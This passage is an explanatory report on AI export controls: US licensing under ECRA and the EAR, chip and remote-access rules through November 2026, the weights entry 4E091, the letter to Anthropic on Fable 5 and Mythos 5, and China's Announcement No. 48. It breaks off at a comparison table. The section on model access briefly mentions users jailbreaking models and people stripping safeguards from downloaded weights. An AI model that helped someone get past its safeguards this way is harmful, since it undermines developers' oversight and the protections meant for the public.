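# Export controls on AI models, who may operate them, and national security as a basis for AI regulation

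## Export controls and frontier models: the basic terms

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or persons. Lawmakers wrote them with shipments in mind. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and high-performance computers among the earlier cases. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability, fits this pattern badly. The model stays on a server while a customer in Toronto or Seoul types a question and reads the reply. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used export law to require the developer Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and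 Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export at all.

### How US export control works

The legal power for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Congress directed the President to control exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within one foreign country to a new user or use. The controls apply to "items", which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as commodities, software and technology. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a machine and the drawings for it are both items. Congress also declared as policy that the government should weigh the effect on the economy before using controls, and use them "only to the extent necessary".

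The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, implements the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar uses, along with some military items. The State Department regulates most weapons. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to nearly everything in the United States, to US-origin items wherever they are, and to foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content (as a rule more than 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries). But an item subject to the EAR may not need a licence. An office chair, for example, is "EAR99", the label for items that appear on no control list, and its maker can ship it to most of the world without a licence.

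Published software and technology fall outside the EAR if the public can get them and is free to pass them on. BIS has made exceptions. For example, files that let a computer-controlled machine tool produce a gun frame stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online.

A machine tool shows how the system works for items on the control list. Suppose an American firm makes a milling machine that moves a cutter along five axes at once. The firm first looks for the machine's Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* divides the list into ten categories and each category into five groups. The machine's number is 2B001, where 2 stands for materials processing, B stands for production equipment, and the three digits indicate, among other things, the reason for control. The full entry is in the eCFR, the government's online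 edition of federal regulations. It covers a five-axis milling machine that can return to the same position within 0.9 micrometres along an axis shorter than a metre. A small machine that is accurate only to within 1.5 micrometres on that measure falls outside the entry, though other entries may cover it. The entry also excludes machines that can make only dental prostheses.

BIS controls the milling machine for national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism reasons. Each reason corresponds to a column in the Country Chart, a table that lists countries down the side. An X in a country's row means that the export needs a licence. In BIS's worked example for exporters, Chad has an X in the second national security column. The milling machine comes under the same column, so a sale to Chad needs a licence unless an exception applies. The machine's entry rules out the usual exception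 for low-value shipments.

BIS (2024) guidance to industry explains that whether an export needs a licence can depend on the end use and the end user, as well as the item and the destination. BIS keeps public lists of foreign parties, the best known being the Entity List, and a sale to a listed party can need a licence when the same sale to an unlisted party in the same country would not. Other rules depend on the end use. BIS restricts supplies to the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries, and because that rule covers any item subject to the EAR, it could in principle apply even to an office chair.

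An export licence is permission for a particular export. BIS can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. The chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" BIS starts with no such presumption. A firm unsure of its position can ask BIS for a classification or for advice, but a favourable answer does not bind BIS to grant a licence later. An export licence is not a permit to sell or operate a product at home, but requiring one can have nearly the same effect as requiring a domestic permit if a company cannot quickly tell its foreign customers from its domestic ones.

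BIS usually changes licence requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also write to a single company. ECRA lets the Commerce Department inform persons "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence, in what is called an is-informed letter. According to BIS, each letter sets out the items or activities covered, the policy for reviewing applications and the way to apply, and a recipient who ignores it faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. The maker of our milling machine might get a letter about one distributor in one country. A competitor that had received no letter could go on selling to that distributor, at least until BIS wrote to it too or put the distributor on a public list.

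The letters can cover items that were on no list the day before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, before its public rule that October. The lawyer in the article complained that the letters can cover unlisted items, and also about unequal treatment. The letters seem to let BIS act quickly and secretly, but they also keep everyone except the recipient from seeing the rule.

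An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If the manufacturer hands the drawings for its milling machine to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Ohio, the law treats that as an export to India, called a deemed export. It needs a licence if sending the same drawings to India would need one. The rule covers only foreign persons, a category that excludes citizens, permanent residents and certain protected groups such as refugees.

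The deemed-export rule depends on a "release", which BIS defines as an inspection that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. *Deemed Export*, a page from SLAC, the national laboratory at Stanford, also gives hands-on training with controlled equipment as an example. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. An engineer who only walks past a machine has probably received no controlled technology, unlike one who learns how to build it. For software, the rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers execute.

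### Chips, weights, access and outputs

A government can restrict four things in AI: the chips that train and run models, the models' weights, access to models over the internet, and individual outputs. Different parties control them, and a rule that works for one may have no effect on another.

Chips are the part of AI most like a machine tool. Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H200. Data-centre operators and cloud companies own most of them, and the big AI developers own some or rent them. Whoever controls enough chips can train a new model, run any model whose weights they have, or rent the capacity to someone else. Chips are physical objects with measurable performance, and BIS lists the advanced ones under numbers such as 3A090 (3 for electronics, A for equipment and components). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim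 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a steady if uneven expansion of these controls since October 2022, directed at companies with headquarters in China. Renting is harder to control, because a Chinese company can use chips in a third country without importing them. BIS adopted a rule on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's design, they make up the complete working model, and they are stored in files that can be copied. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, though it may place a copy with a cloud company, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. A person who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without an account or monitoring by the developer, train it further, and try to remove its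 safeguards. The developer cannot turn that copy off. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created an export classification number, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models. It removed the number in November 2026.

Model access means using a model over the internet, by prompt and reply, without receiving its weights. The developer or its cloud host stays in control and can refuse a customer, keep records, block some requests and close the account. The customer can use the model for whatever its safeguards allow, and sometimes for more if they find a jailbreak (a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block). A customer who sends enough questions can also try distillation, which is training another model on the answers to copy some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek,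 of doing this.

The output is the model's reply, such as a paragraph, a program or a list of flaws in someone's software. The user can keep it, run it or pass it on, whatever later happens to the account. Export law could apply to an output separately from the model that produced it. If a reply contained the information necessary to build a 2B001 milling machine, it might itself be controlled technology, a possibility that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised. Such a control would depend on what each reply contained, and most replies would contain nothing of interest to BIS.

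Access to a model looks roughly like ordering parts from a machine shop. A foreign customer who sends a design to a shop in Ohio and gets finished parts back has used the milling machine without acquiring it or its drawings, though the parts may need their own licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel for BIS to treat model access as an export.

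### Training, holding, operating and using a model

People debating who may "operate" a frontier model often conflate four activities. Training a model means setting its weights, which takes chips, data and skilled staff. Holding a model means having a copy of its weights. Operating one means running it on computers and deciding who can use it and with what safeguards. Using one means sending it prompts and receiving outputs.

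Anthropic trains, holds, operates and uses its own models. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model holds and operates it but did not train it. A law firm with a subscription only uses the model. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model onto its own servers holds, operates and uses it, and if the hospital then adjusts the weights on its own records, it has done some training too. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide how much adjustment should count. BIS took a broad view in its now-abandoned control on weights. For models produced abroad, it included versions that someone had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save computing power).

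Holding a model's weights is also different from operating the model. A thief who has a copy of the weights but no chips can do little with them until he finds a data centre. The operator is harder to identify when a company builds a public chatbot on a model it accesses over the internet. The company chooses its customers and sets some of the safeguards, so it looks like the operator to them. But the model's developer sees the company as another user and can cut off its access.

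These differences determine whom a restriction affects. Limits on chips make it harder to train and operate models but do not stop anyone from holding weights. Limits on weights do not affect subscribers. A ban on access by foreign persons affects subscribers first and, depending on its wording, can also cover a developer's own foreign employees, as the June 2026 order did.

### Main dates, October 2022 to November 2026

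- 7 October 2022: BIS issues controls on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers, according to the National Law Review.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on advanced chips and closed-weight models, with compliance due from 15 May, JD Supra reports.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
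- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves exports of the Nvidia H200 and similar or lesser chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 2 June 2026: The White House releases an executive order that creates a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on the deployment of frontier models, Mayer Brown reports.
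- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic the is-informed letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models for all users, according to Mayer Brown.
- 26 June 2026: A second letter exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, Mayer Brown reports.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule takes effect on chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries; it also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

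## Controls on computing power and who may train a model

American companies don't need an export licence to train an AI model at home. Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit which foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, can train large models, mainly by controlling chips.

Chips suit export control better than anything else in AI because only a few companies can make the advanced ones and customs officers can count them. Chips also can't be copied the way a thief can copy a model's weights, so a buyer who wants twice as many has to find and pay for twice as many.

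Training a frontier model also takes a lot of chips. Regulators often use 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications) as a rough marker for the largest training runs. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

Suppose a developer wants to reach 10^26 operations with Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of the peak.

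- One chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 396 trillion operations per second.
- In 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) it performs about 1.03 × 10^21 operations.
- Reaching 10^26 in 30 days therefore takes about 97,500 chips.
- Reaching it in 300 days takes about 9,750.

The 30-day run needs about 130,000 chips at 30 percent utilisation and 78,000 at 50 percent. An H100 draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the 30-day run needs nearly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. The 300-day run needs a tenth of that power. A control that leaves a company with ten thousand chips would delay a run of this size by most of a year but not prevent it.

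The number of operations used in training is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in under two months, which works out to roughly a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. The company claimed results close to those of the leading American models of the time.

### From the first controls to the H200

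The chip limits of October 2022 depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the H800 in China, which computed about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were H800s. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under control. BIS said the two rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

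In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies.

The government then tightened and later loosened its policy on sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip designed to fit under the 2023 limits. By July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. In December President Trump announced he would allow sales of the much faster H200, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell the H200 case by case.

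The Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions for that review. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can be no more than half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

The cap still allows large exports. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship 100,000 to China. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 (its advantage is memory), so a single company that obtained all 100,000 could complete a 10^26-operation training run in a month. But BIS can still refuse individual licences, and the chips would probably go to several buyers.

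### What the November 2026 rule requires

By then a Chinese company did not need to own chips at all. The existing controls already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to its data centre in Oslo. But a Norwegian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the same Chinese company. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, is mainly an attempt to stop this. (Its text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term that comes from an executive order.)

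The central provision is an end-use control. Suppose an American supplier is about to ship 2,000 H100s to the Norwegian company, which plans to rent them to an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. The supplier now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

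"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Norwegian order is well over that limit, as DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been.

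The threshold is very low compared with frontier training. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. BIS says it wants to cover computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large run from small rentals. The capacity of "linked" data centres counts together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites with 700 chips each would probably count as one if a customer trained a single model across them, but might not if each site ran its own copy of a finished model without sharing work.

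The ownership test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A French engineer in the Paris office of a Hangzhou company therefore counts as a Chinese customer, while a Chinese engineer in the Shanghai office of a German company does not. The deemed-export rule depends instead on the individual's nationality.

A start-up that moves its head office from Hangzhou to Singapore is harder to classify. If it has no Chinese parent, it seems to fall outside the test. But BIS also expects data centres and exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau, and a large Chinese shareholder would at least raise questions.

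BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can rank videos and then train a language model. ByteDance, the Beijing company that founded TikTok, does both. A data-centre operator with a customer like that would need to know what the customer runs as well as who it is.

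The rule also adds a licence requirement based only on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one whoever its customers are. The exclusion covers only the destination requirement, so the end-use control would still apply if the American company rented 2,000 of its Malaysian chips to the Hangzhou laboratory.

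BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a worse status for their country under US export controls. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips, which BIS never enforced.

### How a rule about chips reaches renting

The new rule does not directly treat remote access as an export, though some coverage described it that way. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

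BIS still controls the movement of the chip. When the Norwegian company rents out computing power, nothing that BIS has traditionally called an item crosses a border. But the chips had to be shipped to Norway, and BIS can require a licence for that shipment because of what the buyer will do with them, as it does under its older end-use rules.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If the Norwegian company first rents only to European customers and signs the Hangzhou laboratory a year later, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder of the chips who took no part in the original sale. It also notes that the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement.

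Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is an odd sanction for a licence requirement, and may reflect how little BIS can do about chips that left the United States lawfully, beyond refusing the owner more. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

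Because the end-use control depends on shipments, it also does not cover chips that have never been exported, such as those in a Texas data centre. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They expect further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access itself.

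### The Nvidia affair

The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He left after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The executive was Alice Huang, formerly of the data-centre company Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information, which had described the coming rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, reported that Jensen Huang's ties to her enabled more than $7 billion of sales to China. The two figures may measure different things. Jensen Huang was back at Nvidia by early December,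 according to Nanos and colleagues.

Megaspeed is hard to classify under the ownership test. Johnson calls it a Chinese company, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as based in Singapore. Before November, that classification could have determined whether Nvidia needed a licence to supply it. It matters less now that Singapore is one of the five listed countries.

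*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials had started work on the rule before it. In August, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) reported plans to share a draft with industry as soon as September.

BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before. BIS also skipped the usual round of public comment before the rule took effect, but is accepting comments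 until 19 January 2027.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese training

Nobody can observe how much Chinese companies would have trained without the controls, so the evidence is indirect. In the largest recent estimate of leakage, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, or eleven of the 30-day clusters calculated above. The actual number depends on the mix of chips and on what the power figure includes.

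Much of the data behind this is private, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent first. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but Taiwan doesn't record it as an export to China. But shipments recorded through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too much for ordinary servers and about right for AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in these statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

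I would treat the trade data as good evidence of a large flow and weaker evidence of its exact size.

They cover general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and since January some H200s may have gone to China with a licence. SemiAnalysis also sells its data to investors and has a commercial interest in the subject.

Leakage on this scale would mean the controls have failed to keep large numbers of chips out of China, but they could still slow training. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive late, and a company that collects them in small lots may struggle to connect a hundred thousand in one place. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group could identify, and China had about 15 percent. That estimate covered only a minority of the world's clusters and would have missed hidden ones, so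 China's true share may have been higher.

Developers' own statements suggest that the constraint is real. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. DeepSeek had some reason to blame its shortcomings on a shortage of chips, but it also had reason to play down any weakness.

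The November rule appears to have disrupted renting in its first weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. They also describe data-centre operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips, and banks putting loans on hold. A news summary of their article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), puts the firm's total for delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion. Some of that business may return once companies have licences.

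SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would fit the rule's design, since running a model is easier to divide into small separate blocks than training one. It would also make the supply of chips inside China more important, whether they are smuggled, licensed or made there.

### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

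Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the best-known argument that chip controls backfire. In 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent while Chinese competitors gained motivation and government support. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips to China, but his argument is plausible. A chipmaker needs large customers to pay for its next design and to find the faults in its software. Few Chinese developers had much reason to become such customers for Huawei while they could buy from Nvidia. Once they have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia, and the United States loses influence over them because a Chinese chip needs no American licence.

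Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Its government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls. They also argue that Huawei's main obstacle is a lack of factories that can make advanced chips in quantity, not a lack of demand, and that the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep it from getting those factories. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, that would have been enough for about two of the 30-day clusters for the whole country. Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly.

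The November rule makes it harder for a Chinese designer to get around the shortage by ordering from a foundry abroad. Foundries and chip packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. These restrictions support the reply to Huang only while Chinese factories remain behind.

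Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the next two or three years matter most, the benefit of a chip shortage in China now may outweigh the harm of a stronger Huawei later. Over ten years the tradeoff looks worse, unless the equipment controls remain effective that long. The January 2026 policy on the H200 partly tests Huang's argument. If he is right, Chinese developers who can buy H200s should order fewer chips from Huawei.

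## Controls on model weights in the United States and China

Export law applies more easily to model weights than to model access because weights are a file. When a developer sends that file from California to Oslo, the transfer has a sender, a recipient and a date, much like a shipment of machine tools. The recipient then has the working model, unlike a customer who only types prompts. Mayer Brown makes a similar distinction, saying it is novel for the Commerce Department to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

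Files are much easier to move than chips, though. The open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or take a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Because customs officers have nothing to count, a control on weights depends on the companies that hold them to refuse unlicensed transfers and prevent theft.

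### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States first listed model weights as a controlled item in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, greatly expanded the chip controls and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule classified these weights under the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

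The entry's threshold was 10^26 training operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model that Meta had released by then, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Even a closed model trained with that many operations would have been well below the threshold.

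The control did not apply to open-weight models, regardless of size, consistent with the general exclusion for published technology. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

Commentators usually describe the rule as sorting countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The middle tier was most of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland, and the rule capped the number of advanced chips that each of these countries could import.

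An American developer that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations could have sent the weights to a Japanese company in Tokyo under a licence exception, if both sides met the conditions. A Polish bank that wanted its own copy in Warsaw would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial. The bank could still have used the model over the internet, because 4E091 did not cover access.

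The rule also set security conditions to protect models from theft while letting American and allied companies store and run them in more countries. It updated the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which BIS approves a data-centre operator in advance instead of examining each shipment. Operators had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS also extended the control to some weights that companies produced abroad with controlled American chips, to stop developers from avoiding it by training overseas.

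### How the rule ended

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and 4E091 stayed there for another 18 months. Some commentary mistakenly treats the announcement as the rescission itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove 4E091 until its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Until then, a company that sent covered weights abroad relied on the agency's promise not to enforce it. 4E091 was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

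The American control list no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS can still require a licence for them through an is-informed letter or its end-use rules.

### China's Announcement No. 48

In China, by contrast, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The full text is in the Ministry of Commerce's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

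CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, describes the catalogue as one of the three main documents that list China's controlled exports. The catalogue prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts others, which need a licence. According to CSET's notes on the format, the letter at the end of an entry's code shows whether the technology is restricted (X) or prohibited (J). In 266504X, the draft entry for the largest models, 26 is the year, 65 the industry and 04 the position in the sequence.

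Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft entries in Chinese, gives three thresholds for 266504X. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of them:

- training with at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability at a "globally leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

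The parameter threshold can cover models that fall below the operations threshold. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small share of the parameters is used for each token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards training operations, so the total is 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations threshold, but the model exceeds the draft threshold of 2 trillion parameters by 40 percent. Conversely, a model that used all of its 400 billion parameters on every token would pass 10^26 operations after about 42 trillion tokens, with a fifth of the parameters in the draft threshold.

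Other entries depend on training data instead of size. The draft bans the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and restricts those trained on "important data". Under the Data Security Law of 2021, core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests, and important data is the category below it. These limits apply regardless of how many parameters a model has, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

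The draft also covers know-how. Token Runner lists restricted entries for advanced agents (systems that can split a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and call at least 200 tools), for the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and for the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. Chinese law counts technical services and the transfer of trade secrets as technology exports, so an engineer who teaches a foreign partner how to build such a cluster could need a licence even without sending any files. The same would presumably apply to a developer that sends abroad the training code for a restricted model or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). Because the thresholds are alternatives, a checkpoint saved at 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the operations threshold, could still be restricted for its number of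 parameters, since it already has all of them.

The ministry's spokesperson said that what counts as an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves out of China, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is therefore an export, but offering it through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it prompts, is not. If a Chinese company puts the model on its own cloud overseas, that is also an export, but it can qualify for an automatic licence.

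The controls exclude "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer test, because such deployment puts a copy of some weights on a foreign phone or laptop. The ministry may have assumed that any model small enough to run there is unlikely to matter.

The proposal was milder than some of the options reported earlier. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written while officials were still meeting privately with companies, described options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models, including open ones, inside China. According to Yuyuan Tantian, two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

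### The registration duty

The thresholds are still only a proposal, but one part of the announcement, a registration requirement, has applied since publication. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there, when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China, and in any other case where the ministry gives notice. The ministry's power to add cases by notice looks a little like an is-informed letter, although it requires only registration.

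The change-of-control trigger applies even when a deal transfers no weights. If an American company buys a Hangzhou laboratory and leaves the laboratory's servers in place, the laboratory still has to register.

Exporters report their own identity and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. Registration is not a licence, but some coverage has confused the two. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes the Yuyuan Tantian post as stating that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A closer translation of the Chinese is that they had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered for the open-source release and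 overseas licensing of some of its models. This suggests that companies treat an open-weight release as an export that needs registration.

Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the licence requirements are not yet in force. Large open releases have continued. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), published on 21 November, reports that Moonshot had just released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and calls it the world's largest open model by parameters. That would put it above the 2-trillion threshold.

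### The two schemes compared

| | AI Diffusion Rule (United States) | Announcement No. 48 (China) |
|---|---|---|
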